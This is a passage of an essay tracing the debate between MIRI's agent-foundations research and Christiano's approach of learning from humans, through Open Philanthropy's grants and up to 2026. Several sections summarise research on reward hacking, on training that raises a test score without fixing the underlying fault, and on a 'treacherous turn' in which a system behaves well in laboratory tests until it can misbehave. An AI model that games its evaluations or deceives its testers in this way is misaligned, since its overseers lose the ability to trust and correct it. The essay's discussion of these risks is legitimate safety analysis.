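Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose ideas had influenced MIRI's decision theory, thought Dewey was comparing MIRI's much-criticised programme with Christiano's, which few people had examined. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available. But he estimated that MIRI's had received at least ten times as much online discussion, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on his approach. Various people, some at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's approach without writing down their criticisms. Each might have found a different flaw and thought it tolerable, without knowing about the flaws others had found.

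Christiano agreed with the basic point but replied that his plan was easier to criticise usefully, since he was already writing pseudocode and code for it. He also expected MIRI to face many of the same problems eventually, including the reliability problems that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors share with machine learning. He suggested researchers could inspect a predictor's hypotheses, train a system on cases chosen to make it fail, or let it act only when several models agree. Dai thought these reliability problems meant Solomonoff induction was the wrong ideal, and he would rather replace it than patch it.

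Christiano also made the stronger claim that a solution to MIRI's problems would solve capability amplification. MIRI wanted to break thinking down into steps simple enough for a computer chip, such as one step of logical deduction, and a person can carry out any step that a chip can. Dai was not persuaded, because the solution might be "search all the options and pick the one that scores best on your utility function", and a person has no utility function to consult. He seems to have been right, since according to Taylor, HRAD leaves the objective for someone else to supply.

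Jacob Steinhardt, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, objected that Christiano had also written far less than MIRI to justify his approach. Steinhardt still felt he understood it better, despite having spent more time on MIRI's. Dewey granted that Dai's point had some merit. But like Steinhardt, he had found the case for HRAD much harder to understand beyond the basic version in his post, and he thought the arguments for Christiano's work were more solid even though only Christiano was making them.

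Clear arguments are easier to check, which counts in favor of Christiano's approach, but Dai replied that it may have seemed clear because nobody had yet forced Christiano to add the complications. During 2016 Christiano had added notes to an old post saying that it was "not at all clear" that sufficiently robust learning was possible. Steinhardt also mentioned that he had come up with nearly all his objections himself, and that the one major exception was the objection he felt applied most to Christiano's agenda. That is a small sign that more discussion would have turned up more problems.

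MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky finally put objections from MIRI's side in writing in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He could not see any concrete set-up in which all the parts of Christiano's scheme worked at once. Christiano called the problems "legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them. But according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he still thought that AI resembling current systems would be easier to align than MIRI believed, and that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance.

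### Competing with unsafe AI

Dai's most specific objection was about competition. If an AI's overseers forbid it to use a powerful but dangerous technique, a rival AI with a careless overseer, or none, can still use it and may pull ahead. Anyone who recommends learning from humans therefore has to explain how the restricted AI would keep up. Dai thought HRAD might avoid this race, either by drawing mainstream research towards designs people understand or by giving a safe system a decisive lead in a few important areas.

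Christiano wanted his systems to match unsafe ones but said that his approach did not strictly require it. He added that both research programmes would be easier if society could tolerate a slower safe AI, and he asked critics to hold both to the same goal. Another commenter thought that either approach could in principle remove the problem, but that both were very unlikely to. The commenter expected safety to greatly reduce performance, so a careful developer would already need to be ahead. Soares had offered this commenter Judea Pearl's work on graphical models as an example of an insight that plainly makes AI better. But the commenter had seen no good argument from MIRI for expecting another such insight, and nobody in the thread supplied one.

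### Learning from people in 2026

Training on human feedback is now a standard step in building the AI systems people use. In the basic method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers the second scores highly. Dewey was right that the approach suited existing methods. The competition problem turned out to be mild for this step, because feedback made products more useful, which was reason enough for companies to want it.

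However, developers adopted only part of what Dewey proposed. He wanted people to approve the reasoning itself, but raters mostly judge the finished answer, and much of the later training rewards a correct proof or a working program regardless of how the model reached it. The developers understand the training procedure but far less of the reasoning it produces, which is the situation Taylor described.

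Some developers prepare for the possibility that this training will fail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026, and *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of it. Anthropic wants Claude to be ethical but prioritizes what it calls broad safety, chiefly because it worries that its efforts to instil good values will fail. This priority resembles Christiano's idea of an agent that defers to people while its other settings may be wrong.

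Some evidence supports Dewey's expectation that informative failures would come early. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) studied older Claude models that misbehaved in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. The researchers found a failure in a fairly weak system and reduced it without any theory of ideal reasoning. But when they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its results in separate audits did not, so a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the problem solved.

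Other results suggest that such repairs often don't carry over to new situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its trainers score it. This can lead to misbehaviour in unrelated situations, and training on specially written documents did not prevent that spread. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for the crater argument. Current models know far more about what people approve of than the vague minimum Christiano asked for, but they don't reliably act on that knowledge in new settings.

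Dewey had also thought researchers would be able to tell when a failure called for HRAD-style understanding. These results don't clearly point to a gap in decision theory or logical uncertainty. Training that works in one setting and fails in another is a familiar problem in machine learning, and researchers can study it without a theory of ideal reasoning.

Soares thought a careful team would most likely fail either by hitting a capabilities roadblock or by finding misalignment that was easy to see but that it could not fix in time. A capabilities roadblock has not stopped the leading developers so far. When Kutasov and colleagues tried a direct repair, the problem remained, as in Soares's second case, but the better test score hid it.

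All these results are weak evidence about much stronger systems. Dewey's example of a failure that would not appear early was the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Christiano later estimated a greater than 50% chance that, if AI systems become deceptive in this way, researchers will be able to produce the problem in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies work. But a system capable of a treacherous turn might recognise the laboratory tests and behave well in them.

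## How the case for theory was restated, and what MIRI did next

Dewey had said that his estimate of HRAD would most likely rise if someone used it to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. He had suggested AlphaGo as one such system in the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. A reader there complained that HRAD got no feedback from experiments, and promised to pay more attention once a theory paper proposed an experiment that could disprove it.

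AlphaGo used a neural network to estimate its chance of winning from positions it could not search to the end, and the estimate was sometimes badly wrong. In its fourth game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo blundered at move 79 while estimating its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. An engineer with a theory of logical uncertainty that passed Dewey's test might have known beforehand which positions would cause such errors.

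In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a larger fault in this kind of program without using HRAD. They trained an opponent against KataGo, a free program that uses similar methods and can play better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring before KataGo detected the threat. Logical induction describes the fault well, because the opponent resembles a trader who profits again and again from the same wrong price. But the theory guarantees only that a reasoner that keeps learning will eventually stop such losses, and KataGo's network does not learn as it plays.

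Neither Soares nor Bensinger took up the AlphaGo suggestion in the thread.

### The 2017 grant

In October 2017, three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the grant as by far the largest contribution it had received.

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons for the grant on its page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The main one was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. The outside reviewers in 2016 had not seen logical induction. By then, Open Philanthropy had also made more grants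 in the area and was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement.

The page doesn't mention Dewey, who had been ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth, or reject his doubts. The advisers' opinions, on balance, still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it would not generally have made such a grant because of one review. But it now saw a more robust case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, a description that fits Dewey's 10%. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's technical ability hard to judge, and the review was good evidence that MIRI could do strong technical work. It did not provide any evidence that logical induction could explain a fault in a real system.

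### Deconfusion

A year later MIRI explained why it measured progress differently. In *2018 update our new research directions*, written with other MIRI staff, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim of the research "deconfusion", meaning roughly that people should be able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 is 0, and in 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about such questions. Georg Cantor later supplied the missing idea that two collections are equally large if their members can be paired off. If eight extra items are put in front of the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, the longer list still pairs off with the original, because the extra items can take the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 can take 9, and so on. Adding 8 therefore changes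 nothing, and no rule for subtracting infinity can recover the 8. A student can now learn this without being as clever as Cantor.

Soares judged logical induction by the same standard. It was a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory. That progress excited him more than any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper. He added that working machine learning researchers did not use the theory and that it was not meant to be of practical use to them.

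This goes further than Soares's 2017 comments, in which he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help engineers as Bayesian reasoning does. In the 2018 version, the benefit comes later, when the people building AGI have a clear view of the problem they face. Soares conceded that the evidence of progress so far was mostly abstract arguments, weakly supported by demonstrations of what the new understanding lets people do.

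Soares also mentioned AlphaGo, but for a different purpose from Dewey's. AlphaGo reasons only about a Go board, so nobody needs to worry about it taking over the world, however much computing power it has. Some alignment problems seem to start only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, and a chess program isn't, even though its model of the board is far more accurate. If this is the confusion that matters, explaining a fault in AlphaGo would do little to clear it up.

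Deconfusion is a flawed measure because people can reason coherently about the wrong thing. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe calculated with epicycles for more than a thousand years, and their work was mostly coherent by their own standards. Soares's most convincing example of deconfusion was the debate about AI risk. In 1998, he wrote, serious people still answered the worry with "we could just unplug it", and by 2018 a teenager could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Rohin Shah, who doubted that HRAD would help, accepted this example in a comment on Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work*. He wrote that a claim about unplugging an AI is directly about AI safety, whereas current HRAD work seemed to him further from it.

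### Research behind closed doors

Soares also announced that MIRI had begun writing software to test its ideas, alongside its work on agent foundations. One aim was to find a transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI would also keep most of its new results private.

MIRI chose secrecy partly because nobody could predict whether deconfusion would help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a programmer replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. This shows how large an error might be but doesn't make anything run faster, so an insight of this kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the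 discovery of machine learning. Soares could not rule out that MIRI's insights would prove as useful for building AI. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without first checking whether it was dangerous.

The policy made MIRI much harder to judge, and unpublished research could not produce the evidence or the outside interest that Dewey had hoped for. Soares also expected fundraising to suffer. Even so, in February 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and in 2020 it recommended a further $7.7 million.

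### Four arguments for HRAD

In 2021 Bensinger wrote, in a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, that HRAD researchers look for a "deeper, more general, and less brittle" understanding of intelligence by studying dilemmas in which the usual mathematical models of agents fail. Those models assume, for example, that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, or that it interacts with the world only through fixed channels. HRAD researchers drop such assumptions, so the agent has to reason about itself the same way it reasons about other physical things.

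The 2017 replies did not make clear how MIRI chose its topics. The later restatement included something like a rule for this, which was to find an assumption that is false of every real agent, drop it, and see which parts of the theory no longer work. But neural networks already work without meeting these assumptions, so a gap in the ideal model does not necessarily make a real system dangerous.

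Rice and Manheim wanted to know what the two sides disagreed about. They separated four arguments for HRAD and found that its supporters sometimes used more than one, or left it unclear which they meant.

The most modest case for HRAD is incidental utility, the claim that it teaches people something useful for AI safety, whether or not other research would teach them more. Wei Dai, for instance, thought decision theory could help people understand failures caused by a flawed decision procedure. The main objection is that the work may also help people build more capable AI, which Dai cited as a reason he gave up decision theory himself.

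According to the deconfusion argument, nobody can align advanced AI while still badly confused about how agents reason, and HRAD can reduce that confusion even if it never produces an exact theory. Soares's 2017 remark about helping "in a gestalt way" fits this argument, and Shah's objection to building on inexact theories applies to it. In a comment on Rice's post, David Manheim suggested a better way to think about that objection. He said that every theory loses accuracy as people build on it, and what matters is whether they can tell how much. Economists keep the model of the perfectly rational consumer, which they know is false, partly because they can begin to estimate how false it is, which they can't do for more realistic psychological models. HRAD's supporters have offered no such estimate for the step from their theory to a trained network.

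Precise specification requires a theory exact enough for people to build at least one safe AI from the ground up. Abram Demski of MIRI expected this to be possible eventually. Critics reply that good reasoning may be too messy for any exact theory, or, as Dewey argued, that such a theory may need too much computation to be useful.

The prediction argument requires the most general theory, one that would work on any AI, including a neural network its own designers don't understand. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, was working towards such a theory and compared it to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict how a gas behaves without tracking every particle. Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of alignment, thought this goal too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. She cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure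 can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. The theorem doesn't rule out a rough theory of the systems people actually train, which is closer to what Wentworth had in mind.

Bensinger replied to Rice that deconfusion and precise specification both sounded roughly right to him. He did not think anyone could have a general predictive theory while AGI was still new, and Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for HRAD on the grounds that it would produce one. Dewey's AlphaGo test, however, measures prediction, because the researchers would start with a system that somebody else had designed. Failing the test would therefore have weakened a case for HRAD that MIRI wasn't making.

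This defence weakens another part of MIRI's case. A theory that applies only to AI designed around it can't help if people build the first AGI without such a theory, as Soares expected. To avoid this, MIRI would have to persuade the AGI's builders to use a different design. Otherwise the case for its research depends entirely on deconfusion, the argument that is hardest to check.

### Momentum or fitness?

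According to the page *Something like realism about rationality* on Issa Rice's wiki, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. It names a way of thinking opposed to the worry that reasoning is too messy for an exact theory. In this way of thinking, intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Biologists also need the idea of fitness, but no short equation gives an animal's fitness, because it depends on the whole animal, its genes and its surroundings.

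Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. Human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest anyone had come to copying them. He admitted that people cope with many problems they did not evolve to solve, which might suggest a simple underlying principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, and that doesn't make their fitness any easier to formalise.

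If Ngo was right, precise specification and prediction both fail, but deconfusion can survive. Demski said in 2018 that he didn't believe in a "true rationality out there in the world" and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused. In a 2020 reply to Rice, Ngo wrote that he was very excited about deconfusion too. He wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic, which is a much smaller disagreement than his phrase suggests.

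### MIRI changes course

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the mostly secret research it had started in 2017 had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. Scott Garrabrant, lead author of the logical induction paper, and others continued the earlier work on agent foundations.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to stop developing the most advanced AI, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough. That June it said the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and backed the team, but AI had since advanced quickly, and they had become much more pessimistic that this kind of research would produce significant results in the time left.

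MIRI had concluded that the theory would not come in time, not that it was unnecessary. Its call for a halt depends on the belief that developers can't safely build far more powerful AI with their current understanding. Showing that the theory was unnecessary would require aligning such an AI without it, which nobody has done.

The retreat also has no bearing on Dewey's 10% figure, which assumed that HRAD would mature. It does count against Soares's 2018 forecast that it was "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. Slow progress may mean that the theory needed more years or more people, or that there is no such theory to find, and MIRI's record isn't enough to determine which.

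### The argument in 2026

By August 2026 Ngo had taken up agent foundations himself, after five years of being fairly dismissive of it, and held a view very close to the realism he had once criticised. That month he published a retrospective of AI alignment on LessWrong, in which he cited Dewey's post and blamed Open Philanthropy for keeping agent foundations small.

Ngo thinks that a science advances when new concepts link up and replace the old ones, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at this. A senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him that the best way to follow progress there was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. Dewey might at least have liked that this tests a real system. Ngo objects that engineering success gives little reason to expect good results from a change as large as the arrival of superintelligence, whereas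 some scientific theories have held far beyond the cases their discoverers knew.

Ngo was less fair to Dewey. He wrote that Dewey's main reason for not giving MIRI much money was HRAD's lack of support among AI researchers, and that Dewey was deferring to people who did not yet take the danger seriously. But lack of support was only one of Dewey's three reservations, and the advisers Dewey relied on most, such as Christiano, took the danger very seriously. Ngo's criticism of the funder is better supported. By his figures, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI, so MIRI received roughly 9% of the total. MIRI's share also grew only after someone with a high reputation in machine learning had praised its work, which is consistent with Ngo's complaint about prestige.

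Dai replied that MIRI had been bad at strategy too, because it had spent years planning for a small team to build a self-improving AI. Ngo answered that the first step of this plan was to solve agent foundations, and that a team stuck on that step would do little harm.

Another commenter raised a doubt Ngo himself had once held, that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics. Ngo asked whether the commenter would have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He argued that people who don't understand a subject can't easily tell whether it is messy or only looks that way to them, and that assuming it is messy has been a terrible bet in many fields. Darwin is an awkward example for him, because in 2018 Ngo had used fitness as his model of something that resists exact theory. Natural selection transformed biology without an equation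 for fitness, so the example supports deconfusion better than it supports an exact theory of agents.

Commenters also disagreed about whether theory can come first. One pointed out that steam engines were at work more than a century before thermodynamics. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. Watt denied that Black's theory had suggested the improvement, but he said that Black's way of reasoning and experimenting had helped him. Soares hoped HRAD would give similar general help, though Black had learned his way of working from experiments on heat.

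Someone else asked what insight from agent foundations could help with alignment without also making AI more capable. MIRI had stopped publishing because of this problem. Ngo believed that conceptual work helps alignment more than capabilities, but he acknowledged a major unresolved gap in his argument.

An early contributor to agent foundations, whose work underlies a result on how programs can cooperate by proving things about one another, was blunter. This commenter saw little connection between the field and the alignment of the AI that companies are now developing, and called the field "only" an extremely enjoyable branch of mathematics and philosophy. Dewey's largest doubt had been similar: that HRAD would not fit real systems. Ngo partly agreed, telling another commenter that developers had come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But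 he thought this settled only how people would build AGI, not which research would make it safe.
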